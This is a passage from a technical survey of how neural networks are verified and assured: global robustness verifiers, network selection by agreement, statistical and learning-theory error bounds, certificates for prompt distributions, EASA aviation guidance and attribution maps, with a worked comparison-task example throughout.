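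Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks’ Global Robustness*, compute the smallest confidence margin above which a given change to the input never alters the class. They define the margin as the difference between the highest class score and the next highest, which avoids softmax. Their tool handles small changes to every pixel and six other kinds of change, including rotation, brightness and covering part of the image. For one classifier of handwritten digits, they computed the margin above which blackening a 3 by 3 square in the centre can never change a "2" into a "3". The tool found the exact value within three hours. Searches based on sampled images gave a value about three times too low, which would have led anyone relying on it to treat some vulnerable answers as safe.

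The guarantee covers every possible array of pixels, including noise, so the true threshold for real digits may be lower than the one the tool computes.

### How far verifiers for global robustness reach

Analysing the two copies separately ignores the fact that their inputs are close. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example network that computes ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) for inputs between 0 and 1. The paper's standard bounds place the network's output between 0 and 3. Those bounds alone would allow the outputs of two copies to differ by up to 3, even if both received the same input.

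Following the difference between the copies from layer to layer works better. If each input differs by at most e between the copies, then x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each differ by at most 2e. A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the outputs differ by at most 4e, which is 0.004 for e = 0.001.

If a verifier cuts an input range at 0.5 and analyses each half separately, it misses pairs that lie across the cut, such as 0.4999 and 0.5001. Athavale and colleagues therefore let the two parts overlap slightly, and they prove that every pair falls into at least one part.

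Their tool, TwoSafe, also avoids the approximate softmax. If a class has a confidence above 0.9, its score must exceed every other score by at least 2.2, and that condition is linear. They add a weaker, two-sided version of the property, which forbids a change of class only when the network is confident at both inputs. The weaker version is reasonable where a person reviews all low-confidence answers. The table gives some of their results, with a limit of two hours per query.

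| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | e | Confidence above | Original property | Two-sided property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam prediction | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | proved in 1.5 s | proved in 2.0 s |
| Particle classification | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.8 | out of time | proved in 58 s |
| Particle classification | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | proved in 0.7 s | proved in 38 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.6 | out of time | proved in 6,914 s |
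| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.99 | proved in 182 s | proved in 146 s |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | proved in 1.4 s | proved in 11 s |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.6 | out of memory | counterexample in 11 s |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.9 | out of time | proved in 11 s |

On the three larger networks, the 2024 tool ran out of time or memory or returned false counterexamples. TwoSafe is considerable progress, but the networks are still tiny next to the image classifiers in the competition for local robustness, and most of the changes are very small. Verification time depends on more than size. The activity recognition network, which guesses from sensor readings whether a person is walking or standing, is the largest but among the quickest to verify, probably because its training pushed many weights towards zero. TwoSafe needed no splits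 to verify it, whereas the two-sided proofs for ACAS Xu took between 2,838 and 168,798.

"Global" also means within a box of inputs that the user chooses. For activity recognition and particle classification, the box is the whole normalised input range. For ACAS Xu, it is much narrower, with three of the five inputs varying by at most 0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1.

SABRE, a tool by Fukuda and colleagues, checks the version of global robustness that limits the difference between outputs. It splits a problem according to which of two runs gives a unit the larger input, while older methods split on whether the unit's input is positive in a single run. In a small example, splitting on a single run bounds the output difference between −0.15 and 0.15, and splitting on the comparison narrows this to between −0.067 and 0.15. On 817 problems with networks for collision avoidance, digits, small photographs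 and traffic signs, SABRE solved more problems in less time than the older way of splitting. It is sound but incomplete, so it leaves some problems undecided.

### Several networks on one input

Without a relation like the swap, a user can compare a network with others that learned the same task. Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, propose this as a way of choosing networks that will work outside their training data. They start from what they call the Karenina hypothesis, after the first sentence of Tolstoy's novel. It holds that successful decision rules resemble one another, while each unsuccessful rule fails in its own way. If so, networks that agree everywhere are probably right. The method has five steps:

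1. Train several networks with the same architecture on the same task, changing only the random seed, which affects such things as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Discard any that do badly under training conditions.
2. Choose a range for each input that covers the situations of interest, including those missing from training.
3. For each pair of networks, find the largest difference between their outputs anywhere in this range. This number is the pair's disagreement threshold.
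4. Give each network a disagreement score, which is the average of its thresholds with all the other networks.
5. Remove the 25% of networks with the highest scores and recompute the scores among the rest. Repeat until the scores are nearly equal or a set number of rounds is over.

In the third step, the joined network feeds one input to both members of the pair, and the verifier checks whether some input in the range makes their outputs differ by at least α. A binary search then narrows down the largest such α. For Networks A and B, with inputs from 0 to 5, the difference is |x2 − 2|. If the search starts between 0 and 8, the first query, for α = 4, returns UNSAT, so the largest such α is below 4. The queries for 2 and 3 return SAT, the one for 3.5 returns UNSAT, and further queries narrow the range down to 3, the difference at x2 = 5.

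Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, report the fullest tests, on four tasks:

- **Cartpole:** a network moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The training platform ran from −2.4 to 2.4, and the check covered positions from −10 to 10.
- **Mountain Car:** a network drives a car out of a valley. The new conditions had a higher goal and a start with the car moving fast in the wrong direction.
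- **Aurora:** a network sets the rate at which a computer sends data over the internet, from 30 measurements of recent traffic. In training, the initial rate was 0.3 to 1.5 times what the link could carry. In the new conditions it was up to 8 times.
- **Arithmetic:** a network adds the first two of ten numbers. The training numbers ran from −10 to 10, and the check covered −1,000 to 1,000.

All the networks in each pool did well under training conditions. Amir and colleagues ran them under the new conditions to find out which ones failed. The last column gives the chance that the same number of networks, chosen at random, would include none that failed.

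| Task | Networks in the pool | Failing in new conditions | Kept by the method | Failing among those kept | Chance of no failures at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 16 | 11 | 3 | 0 | 1.8% |
| Mountain Car | 16 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 18% |
| Aurora | 16 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 6.3% |
| Arithmetic | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 8.3% |

No single row is overwhelming evidence, and the Mountain Car result shows little. But four random choices would all avoid failures only about once in 60,000 attempts, so the method clearly does better than chance. The arithmetic test was easier than it looks, because Amir and colleagues trained 50 networks and put only the five best and five worst into the pool.

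The method also discards many good networks, including seven of the twelve that succeeded at Mountain Car, so removal is weak evidence of a fault. The surviving networks may still be inaccurate. In the arithmetic task, where the true sums lie between −2,000 and 2,000, three selected networks had worst errors between 57 and 85 on 5,000 sampled inputs. Averaging their outputs reduced the worst error to 36.

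The distance between two networks' outputs also depends on the task. For Aurora and arithmetic, it is the plain difference between the outputs. For Cartpole and Mountain Car, where the sign of the output gives the direction of the push, the definition counts only inputs on which both networks push the same way. It therefore adds no penalty when the networks push in opposite directions, which seems odd for a measure of disagreement.

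### Whether the comparison needs a verifier

The four tasks took about 84,000 queries, and 12 of the Aurora queries had not finished after 12 hours. Amir and colleagues therefore tried faster ways of finding the largest disagreement. A gradient method starts from some input and moves it in the direction that increases the difference between the two networks fastest. Any difference it finds is real, but a larger one may exist elsewhere. The method can therefore make two networks look more alike than they are, so a bad network can be kept.

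Sixteen networks form 120 pairs. On Cartpole, the gradient method matched the verifier's threshold for 56 pairs, gave too low a threshold for 61, and failed to find outputs of both signs for 3. On Mountain Car, the counts were 38, 35 and 47. In both tasks, the final selection contained at least one failing network under each of three removal rules.

On Aurora, the case for using the verifier is much weaker. A single gradient step matched 70 of the 120 thresholds, and repeated steps matched 104. Under the rule that removes the worst 25%, both selections contained only good networks. A bad network remained under only one of the alternative rules. For a second set of Aurora networks, trained for longer, one gradient step was enough under all three rules.

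Random sampling gave similarly mixed results. With 1,000 random inputs in place of the verifier, the 25% rule picked the same three Cartpole networks as the verifier had after 48,000 queries. On Mountain Car and the first set of Aurora networks, some selections based on samples included failing networks. It seems sensible to start with samples and gradients, which can expose large disagreements, and then use the verifier on the networks that remain.

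### When the wrong networks agree

The Karenina hypothesis can fail, and then a perfect verifier makes the wrong selection. Add a third network to the running example:

- Network C computes 1.1·(x1 − 2).

C has the same fault as B and gives the same answer as B on every input, since both scores are positive exactly when x1 is above 2. All three networks answer correctly on the training data, where x2 is always 2. With inputs from 0 to 5, the disagreement thresholds are:

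- A and B: 3, reached at x2 = 5
- A and C: 3.3, reached at (5, 5)
- B and C: 0.3, reached at x1 = 5

A's disagreement score is the average of 3 and 3.3, or 3.15. B's is 1.65 and C's is 1.8. A has the highest score, so the method removes A, the only correct network. B and C then both score 0.3, and the procedure stops with two networks that agree closely over the whole range.

Agreement between networks is evidence of correctness only if their errors are independent. A new random seed changes the starting weights and the order of the examples, but the networks still learn the same task from the same kind of data. If the data contain a shortcut, many of the networks may learn it and make the same errors.

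In the four tasks, wrong networks tended to disagree. Among the Cartpole networks that the method removed, the average threshold was 8.44 for pairs of failing networks and 4 for pairs of successful ones. This is why the method could find good networks in a pool where 11 out of 16 were bad. The relative gap was much narrower on the first set of Aurora networks, where the averages were 26.2 for failing pairs and 20.7 for successful ones. Testing the hypothesis on a new task would require already knowing which networks fail there, which is what the method is meant to find out.

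Amir and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a single right solution. Two controllers that reach the same goal by different routes raise each other's disagreement scores, even though neither is wrong.

Disagreements are more useful for choosing which inputs to label. A query for inputs on which A and B give opposite answers can return (3, 5), where A scores −2 and B scores 1. One of them must be wrong, and labelling this one input shows that it is B. The same label also rules out C. The swap check would have caught B and C without any label, because it relies on a fact about the task and not on assumptions about how networks fail.

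### Recognising an empty pass

A network that gives every input the same score satisfies monotonicity, dependency fairness and every version of global robustness. Several such networks with the same score would also agree perfectly, and a network that always outputs 0 passes the swap check. Requiring the score to change somewhere rules out these networks. For the swap check, that means requiring a non-zero score whenever x1 and x2 differ. The reversed rule, x2 − x1, still passes, but one labelled example is enough to show that it is wrong.

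The condition on confidence creates a less obvious kind of empty pass. With inputs from 0 to 5, B's score never falls below −2, so its confidence in "x1 is not larger" never exceeds 0.88. At a threshold of 0.9, no two confident inputs get different answers, so B passes the two-sided property for every e. A, whose scores range from −5 to 5, fails once e exceeds about 2.2.

Athavale and colleagues (2026) warn of this risk. As a light safeguard, TwoSafe tests the centres of the regions it analyses for an input that reaches the required confidence. It found one for every network except ACAS Xu, so the ACAS Xu proofs in the table may be empty. For the two-sided property, the user needs a confident input in each of at least two classes. One confident input is not enough, since B is confident at (5, 0), where it scores 3, and its pass is still empty.

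A simple precaution for any relational check is to run it on a network that ought to fail before trusting a pass. A constant network is the easiest to build. For the comparison task, B is a better choice because its answers vary and it gets every training example right. B passes the monotonicity check and has a larger robust radius than A, so neither property can show that a network compares the two numbers.

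## Bounding how often a network is wrong across scenarios

Relational checks can expose errors, but they cannot put an upper limit on how often a network is wrong. To set one, an engineer needs correct answers for a sample of inputs and a way to reason from the sample to the inputs outside it. The simplest method is a held-out test, which uses labelled inputs not used in training. "Right across scenarios" can then be expressed as an upper limit on the error rate, with a stated confidence, for each scenario (a described kind of situation, such as night driving in rain).

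### What a test without failures establishes

Suppose the network's true error rate is p, and the engineer tests it on n inputs drawn independently from the situations it will meet. The chance that it gets all of them right is (1 − p)^n. This chance shrinks as p grows, so the engineer can look for the error rate at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

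This value is the 95% upper bound on the error rate. For n = 3,000 it is about 0.1%, and 3/n is a good approximation for any large n. If the true rate were above the bound, a test of this length would find an error at least 95% of the time. The probability that the true rate is below the bound also depends on how good such networks usually are, so it may not be 95%.

A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the bound to 0.16%, and ten failures raise it to about 0.56%. The engineer cannot get back to 0.1% by retraining on the failures and repeating the test, because those inputs are no longer held out. The bound also rises, to 0.25%, if the engineer tries 100 networks on the same 3,000 inputs and keeps one with no failures, because a bad network is more likely to pass by chance when so many are tested.

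The assumption of independence often fails. Consecutive frames from a car's camera show nearly the same scene, so a network that is wrong on one frame is likely to be wrong on the next. In the extreme case, where the network is either right on every frame of a drive or wrong on every frame, 3,000 frames from 60 drives amount to only 60 trials, and the bound is 4.9%.

### Twenty scenarios instead of one

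A low overall error rate can hide a scenario in which the network does badly. Suppose 1% of the test inputs show night driving in rain. If the network makes no errors on 3,000 test inputs, only about 30 of them show that scenario, so the 95% upper bound on its error rate there is 9.5%. To lower that bound to 0.1%, an engineer needs about 3,000 inputs of that kind, again with no errors.

With 20 scenarios, each bound also needs a higher confidence level. A 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, and with 20 independent bounds the chance that at least one is too low can reach 64%. To keep that overall chance to 5%, the engineer can allow each scenario a twentieth of it, or 0.25%. A bound of 0.1% then requires n clean trials, where (1 − 0.001)^n = 0.0025, which gives about 6,000 per scenario and 120,000 in all. The higher confidence level only doubles the trials for each scenario,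 because n grows with the logarithm of the number of scenarios. The larger increase, a factor of 20, comes from needing a separate sample for every scenario.

### When the inputs change

All these bounds assume that the network will meet the same mix of inputs as the test. Network B, which computes x1 − 2, makes no errors when x2 is 2. A test of 3,000 such inputs would give it a bound of 0.1%, and the bound would be correct. Now let both numbers vary evenly and independently from 0 to 5, so that the possible inputs fill a square with an area of 25. B is wrong in two triangles:

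- If x1 is above 2 but below x2, B answers "x1 is larger" when it isn't. This triangle has two sides of length 3 and an area of 4.5, or 18% of the square.
- If x1 is below 2 but above x2, B fails to recognise that x1 is larger. This triangle has two sides of length 2 and an area of 2, or 8% of the square.

B's error rate is therefore 18% + 8% = 26%, the same figure that the swap check gave.

If no kind of input becomes more than k times as common as it was in the test, the error rate can rise at most k-fold. An error-free test of 3,000 inputs would then still give a bound of 1% for k = 10. For B no such k exists, because inputs with x2 different from 2 go from never occurring to nearly always occurring. The rule helps when familiar situations change in frequency, such as more night driving in winter, but not with situations that the test left out.

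### Bounds from learning theory

A held-out test uses up labelled data that could have gone into training. Generalisation bounds, which come from learning theory, instead use the network's error rate on its training data to put an upper limit on its error rate on new inputs. The training error rate is biased because training selects a network that does well on those examples. The bounds correct for this much as one would when choosing among 100 networks, but the number of candidates is enormous.

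One version, a compression bound, measures the number of candidates by the length of a description. Before training, the researcher fixes a code that assigns a string of bits to every possible network. If the trained network's string has b bits and the network gets all n training examples right, then with 95% confidence:

error rate ≤ (0.69·b + 3) / n

The 3 also appears in the held-out bound, and the 0.69·b is added because the network was chosen after seeing the data. For a network with a million 32-bit weights and 50,000 examples, the formula bounds the error rate at 44,000%. Researchers call a bound above 100% vacuous. To get below 100%, the network would have to fit into about 72,000 bits, or one bit for every 14 weights.

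PAC-Bayes bounds, which McAllester introduced in 1999, replace the code with a probability distribution. The researcher chooses a distribution P over networks, called the prior, before seeing the data. Training produces a second distribution Q, concentrated on networks that fit the data. A common form of the bound, at 95% confidence, is:

average error of Q ≤ average training error of Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n / 0.05)) / 2n)

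KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q has moved from P. It is small if many networks that were likely under P also fit the data. The guarantee covers the average over networks drawn from Q, so it doesn't directly apply to a single deployed network.

As *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) explains, the classical bounds are vacuous for large networks mainly because of the number of parameters. Better priors and compression have made non-vacuous bounds possible. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites three landmarks: Dziugaite and Roy's 2017 non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples, Zhou and colleagues' 2019 compression approach for ImageNet-scale networks, and Lotfi and colleagues' 2024 bounds for large language models.

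A bound can be non-vacuous and still be loose, as recent figures for language models show. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds a model's loss when it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is measured in bits, and lower is better. The method counts the tens of thousands of internal features that the model actively uses, rather than its parameters.

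| Model | Samples | Measured loss | Bound | Loss of a random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 32,000 | 7.37 | 20.11 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 Small | 200,000 | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 32,000 | 6.44 | 15.42 | 17.97 |
| Gemma-2B | 200,000 | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |

A loss of 7.37 bits means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of 1 in 165. The best bound for GPT-2 Small guarantees only about 1 in 29,000, compared with 1 in 50,000 for a random guess. The bound in the table is more than 7 bits above the measured average. With 200,000 independent held-out samples and a loss capped at 20 bits per token, a standard formula would give a 95% bound within 0.06 bits of that average.

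Held-out tests give tighter bounds because the engineer fixes the network before looking at the test data, so the length of its description adds nothing to the bound and only the 3 remains in the formula. To match an error-free test on 3,000 inputs, a compression bound using 50,000 training examples would need a network that can be described in at most 68 bits, about the size of two ordinary weights.

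Learning-theory bounds are better suited to cases where very little is trained. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* applies them to choosing a prompt, the text that instructs a language model, without changing the model's weights. Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and it gets 200 examples right. Treating all possible prompts as equally likely gives a bound of about 110% on the error rate. If a prior that favours ordinary language reduces the chosen prompt's description length to 60 bits, the bound falls to 22%. Testing the prompt on 200 fresh examples without an error would give a bound of 1.5%, so the learning-theory bound is most useful when no examples can be spared for testing.

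*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends these bounds to models that learn from rewards a program can check. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) uses a surrogate, a second model that is easier to certify. In general, if a surrogate is wrong on at most 2% of inputs and the large network disagrees with it on at most 3%, then the large network is wrong on at most 5%. Measuring disagreement requires no labels, so this could be a practical way to use unlabelled data.

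None of these bounds would expose Network B, because they too hold only if new inputs come from the same source as the training data. B is also very simple, so its bound is low. If its rule takes 20 bits to describe and it gets 50,000 examples right, the compression bound on its error rate is 0.03%, which is correct as long as x2 stays at 2.

### Putting a model of the weather into the query

If the important conditions are missing from the data, an engineer can try to generate them. One way is to include a learned image generator in the specification, as mentioned in the section on stating properties. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) did this in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, where they formulated a verification query for changes such as fog, brightness and blur.

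Their generator takes an image x and a short list of numbers z, and produces a changed version of x. It learns from pairs of images, one clean and one changed. Different values of z give, for example, different amounts or patterns of fog, and z = 0 gives the average change for that image. Wu and colleagues feed the generator's output into the classifier, forming one network with z as its input. In the query, P is "z has length at most δ" and Q is "some wrong class scores at least as high as the right one". An UNSAT answer proves that the classifier is right on every version of x that the generator can produce with z in that range.

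Image generators usually end in a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, and verifiers for piecewise linear networks cannot handle it exactly. Wu and colleagues enclose each sigmoid between two straight lines. If the verifier finds a counterexample, they check it against the true sigmoid. If it is false, they add a bound made of two line segments that rules it out and run the verifier again. For one pair of networks and fog on small photographs, this raised the average largest δ they could prove from 0.273 to 0.287. Line bounds without any search had reached 0.219.

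They then took the first 100 test images that a classifier got right and tried to prove each one safe within 20 minutes. The table gives how many images were proved safe for some of the changes.

| Images | Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Handwritten digits | blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| Handwritten digits | rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
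| Handwritten digits | shear (slanting the digit) | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Small photographs | brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| Small photographs | fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

Each proof covers infinitely many versions of one image, but generalising from these 100 images to others again relies on statistics. If they are a fair sample of the images the classifier gets right, 96 proofs imply with 95% confidence that the verifier could certify at least 91% of all such images. The numbers are hard to compare between rows because the scale of δ depends on the generator and the image, so a δ of 0.2 may be a mild change in brightness but a severe shear. The verifier may also have run out of time on some of the 96 sheared digits it did not certify.

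Wu and colleagues also compared digit classifiers trained in four ways, which all got 97% or 98% of ordinary test digits right. On digits that the generator had sheared, the classifier trained the standard way got 71.6% right, and one trained with added examples of the expected change got 96.5%. The other two had similar scores, 78.7% and 79.5%, but for δ = 0.1 the verifier could certify 37.0% of images for the first and 73.8% for the second. Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy under a shift is a poor guide to robustness. Part of the gap in certification may come from the verifier, though, because the classifier with 73.8% was trained on adversarial examples, which often makes a network easier to verify.

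*The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) includes a benchmark with this kind of query, which joins a generator of sheared digits to a digit classifier. In 2022, Wu and colleagues could not verify classifiers as large as a ResNet. Verifiers have improved since then, but they must still handle the generator's units as well as the classifier's.

### If the generator is wrong

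A generator can be wrong in two ways. First, it may produce images that no camera would take, so the verifier can return counterexamples that do not matter. A person can easily identify these by looking at the image and deciding whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. Wu and colleagues consider this an advantage of the method, since a bad image shows where the generator needs more training.

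A generator that leaves out changes that do occur is more dangerous, because a successful proof produces no image to inspect and the omission can go unnoticed. Wu and colleagues cite a theoretical result that gives some reassurance. If the generator has trained well enough, with high probability, for a real pair of clean and changed images, some short z produces an image close to the changed one. They acknowledge that the conditions may not hold in practice, and they recommend checking the generated changes as well as the counterexamples.

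A held-out test could make that check more precise. An engineer could collect pairs of real photographs that the generator has not seen, and search the permitted range for a z that reproduces each foggy photograph to within a small distance. If the search succeeds for all of 3,000 independent pairs, the generator misses at most 0.1% of such cases, with 95% confidence. The verifier would also have to cover that small distance around every generated image. The result would combine a proof about the generator's images with a statistical bound on how often real foggy images fall outside the set the proof covers. It would hold only for the kinds of fog in the photographs.

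The label can also be wrong, because the query assumes that the right answer for x stays right for every generated version. This is reasonable for light fog, but if the fog is thick enough to hide the road sign, there is no longer a right answer. In the comparison task, a generator that started at (3, 2) and raised x2 to 5 would wrongly make B look better than A, as the local robustness check did. When a change can affect the right answer, the generator has to produce the new label along with the new input.

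### Certificates for distributions of prompts

Verifiers cannot yet handle a full-size language model, and a small distance around a prompt has no obvious meaning. Researchers have therefore gone back to sampling, but from exactly defined distributions. Early examples are two QuaCer methods from 2024, QuaCer-B for bias and QuaCer-C for questions that require combining several facts. Both produce a certificate, which is a confidence interval for the probability that the model responds acceptably to a prompt drawn from a stated distribution. Computing the interval requires only the model's responses, so the methods also work for models whose weights are secret.

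*Lumos* (2025) provides a way to write such distributions as short programs. One of its examples uses PrimeKG, a medical knowledge graph, which is a database of drugs, diseases and the relations between them. Each prompt comes from these steps:

1. Pick a drug at random.
2. Pick a disease that the drug treats, and a second disease for which doctors should not prescribe it.
3. Ask which drug treats the first disease and is contraindicated for the second.
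4. Pick three other drugs as wrong options, leaving out any that would also be correct.
5. Shuffle the four options, and add background text about the drug and the two diseases.

The graph supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. *Lumos* also includes examples on bias, privacy and the safety of models with image inputs.

The certificate is a standard confidence interval. If a model answers 200 of 250 sampled questions correctly, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 75% to 85%. With 800 correct out of 1,000, it narrows to between 77% and 82%. The lower end should be well above 25%, which a model could reach by guessing. The interval is for the model's accuracy on all the questions the program could generate, most of which nobody has asked.

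The guarantee is about an average, so a model with 99% accuracy may still be wrong every time about one particular drug. It also doesn't cover people who search for prompts that make the model fail, because they aren't drawing from the distribution, and their success rate can be much higher than the certified error rate. The result also depends on how the distribution is defined. If the program selects every drug with equal probability, a rarely prescribed drug counts as much as aspirin, which doesn't match the mix of questions doctors actually ask. All the questions have the same wording, and because they include background text, they test reading as much as medical knowledge. If the graph lacks a relation between a drug and a disease, one of the "wrong" options may be right.

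A certificate like this improves on an ordinary benchmark score mainly by making the distribution explicit. Readers can inspect the program, change any step they object to, and sample again. With a fixed list of benchmark questions, it is often unclear what larger set the list represents.

### How aviation guidance defines the operating domain

Aviation regulators want the applicant to state the range of conditions before offering any evidence about the network. The concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) (second issue, March 2024) describes these conditions at two levels. The operational domain lists the conditions under which the whole system should work. The operational design domain (ODD) refines them for the part that contains the trained model, in enough detail to guide the choice of data. The ODD also serves as a reference for monitoring inputs once the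 system is in service.

The concept paper then calls for "learning assurance", meaning planned and systematic work to show that errors in the learning process have been found and corrected and that the model generalises well enough. Much of this concerns the data, which must be correct, complete and representative. In a paper for a conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) suggests questions for regulators to ask applicants, including what the system should not be used for, whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions and edge cases, and how the operator will notice that the data have drifted.

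For the comparison task, an ODD might state that x1 and x2 both range from 0 to 5. Anyone comparing the data with that description would notice that x2 is always 2 without examining the network, which is a good reason to write the domain down first. This check works only for conditions that someone thought to list, and, as with legal inputs in general, the list is much harder to write for a camera.

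Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) describe their paper, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, as the first rigorous treatment of ODDs for aviation. But *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA still gives applicants only limited guidance on how to define the two domains and trace them through to the network.

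EASA's 2024 paper also gives generalisation bounds as an example of an objective for which methods of showing compliance are still immature when models learn from unlabelled data. EASA would initially accept such models only at level D, the second lowest of five criticality levels for airborne equipment. It excluded models that learn from labelled data from the two highest levels, A and B. EASA has looked for better methods through a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval, which studied how to assess generalisation, data completeness and robustness.

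Testing alone could not show that a network is safe enough for the most critical uses. For large aeroplanes, regulators expect a catastrophic failure to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of 3/n, showing this at 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure. Engineers need other grounds for confidence, such as independent backup systems or, perhaps, estimates of how often rare failures occur, calculated from the network's weights.

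The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, which they hope regulators will recognise as an acceptable way to show compliance. According to their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first version covers only models that learn from labelled data and stop learning before deployment. It sets requirements for performance, data quality and process, and treats safety largely as meeting stated performance thresholds. For airborne equipment, it goes up to level C, the same limit as EASA's. For air traffic software, the draft allows a level that EASA's 2024 paper excluded, so applicants cannot assume that following the standard will satisfy EASA.

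Neither the standard nor the regulation is final as of December 2026. In August 2025 the two bodies aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. By April 2026, EUROCAE (2026) had moved the target to the third quarter, and its *WG-114* page now lists the document as a draft due on 31 December. EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had yet to respond to them. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

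EASA (2026) has released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that can operate without a person present. Reinforcement learning makes it harder to declare a domain, because the system's own actions partly determine which situations it encounters. The joint standard defers reinforcement learning, and EUROCAE plans a report on the gaps for June 2027.

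## Finding which input features a decision depends on

A low error rate does not show which input features a network's answers depend on. Network B, for example, ignores x2 but makes no errors while x2 stays at 2. Someone who suspects this kind of fault can check which features affect the answers. The quickest method is to compute a score for each feature. Changing the features and recording what happens to the answers gives better evidence, and on small networks a verifier can prove that certain features are enough to determine the answer.

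### Scoring each pixel

An attribution map gives every input feature a number for its contribution to one answer. For an image, people usually draw these numbers as a heatmap over the picture. One common method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), divides the network's output score among the units in the previous layer, in proportion to what each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels, whose scores add up to the output score.

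For a single weighted sum, LRP assigns each input the product of its weight and its value. At (3, 5), Network A's score of −2 splits into 3 for x1 and −5 for x2. Network B's score of 1 splits into 3 for x1 and 0 for x2, and the constant −2 makes up the rest. Here the map correctly shows that only A uses x2.

In the best-known use of LRP, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) applied it to a classifier that recognised horses. In some horse pictures, LRP assigned much of the score to a photographer's watermark in the corner. The watermark was far more common in horse pictures than in others, so it was a shortcut, a feature that is correlated with the right answer but doesn't determine it. When Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted the watermark onto a picture of a car, the classifier's answer changed to "horse". Researchers call this reliance on a shortcut the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed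 to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from its questioner.

That edit is direct evidence of a shortcut. The map is weaker evidence, because a watermark might get a high score even in a network that had not learned to use it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this possibility. They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the data:

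- In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so it was a clue to the answer.
- In the second, half the dogs and half the cats had it, so it was no clue.
- In the third, no picture had it.

They trained 25 networks on each version and applied five attribution methods, including two variants of LRP, to the same test pictures with and without the watermark. For each map, they divided the average score in the watermarked area by the average score over the whole picture. If maps reflect what a network has learned, this ratio should be much higher for networks trained on the first version than for those trained on the second.

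It was only slightly higher. For all three groups of networks, the ratio was about 1 without a watermark and about 2 with one. Whether the test picture had a watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the network was trained on the first or the second version explained only 2% or 3%. The highest ratios came from networks trained on the third version, which contained no watermarked pictures. Even an edge-detection filter, which involves no trained network, highlighted the watermark.

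The maps may be right about these pixels. The networks trained without watermarks became less accurate when watermarks appeared, so the watermarked pixels did influence their answers. A feature can also help a network without carrying information about the class. Suppose one sensor measures an object's brightness plus glare, and a second measures glare alone. The best rule subtracts the second reading from the first, so the second sensor gets a large score even if glare is equally common in every class. Clark and colleagues call such a feature a suppressor. An evenly spread watermark could be one, because a network can learn to subtract it from the animal behind it and would perform worse if prevented from doing so.

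The results of some methods also depend on how the data encode the picture. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with 0 for the brightest colour and 1 for the darkest, so the picture would look the same to a person. For two of the five methods, the watermark now lowered the ratio in all three groups. The running example shows how this can happen. If we replace x2 with u = 5 − x2, Network A becomes x1 + u − 5, which is the same function. At (3, 5), u is 0, so LRP gives u a score of 0 and A's map looks just like B's.

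Clark and colleagues tested one type of network, with the attribution methods at their default settings, so other combinations may do better. The small difference between the first two groups was consistent, so the maps do contain some information about what the networks learned. But measuring that difference took many networks trained on data without the shortcut, and an auditor with one finished network has no such networks to compare it with. A map can still identify features worth changing with little compute.

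### Changing the feature and testing again

Clark and colleagues also measured how well each group of networks told cats from dogs on each version of the data. The table gives the AUROC, the percentage chance that a random dog picture gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture, which would be 50 for guessing.

| Watermark in training | Test: 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Test: half of each | Test: none |
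|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

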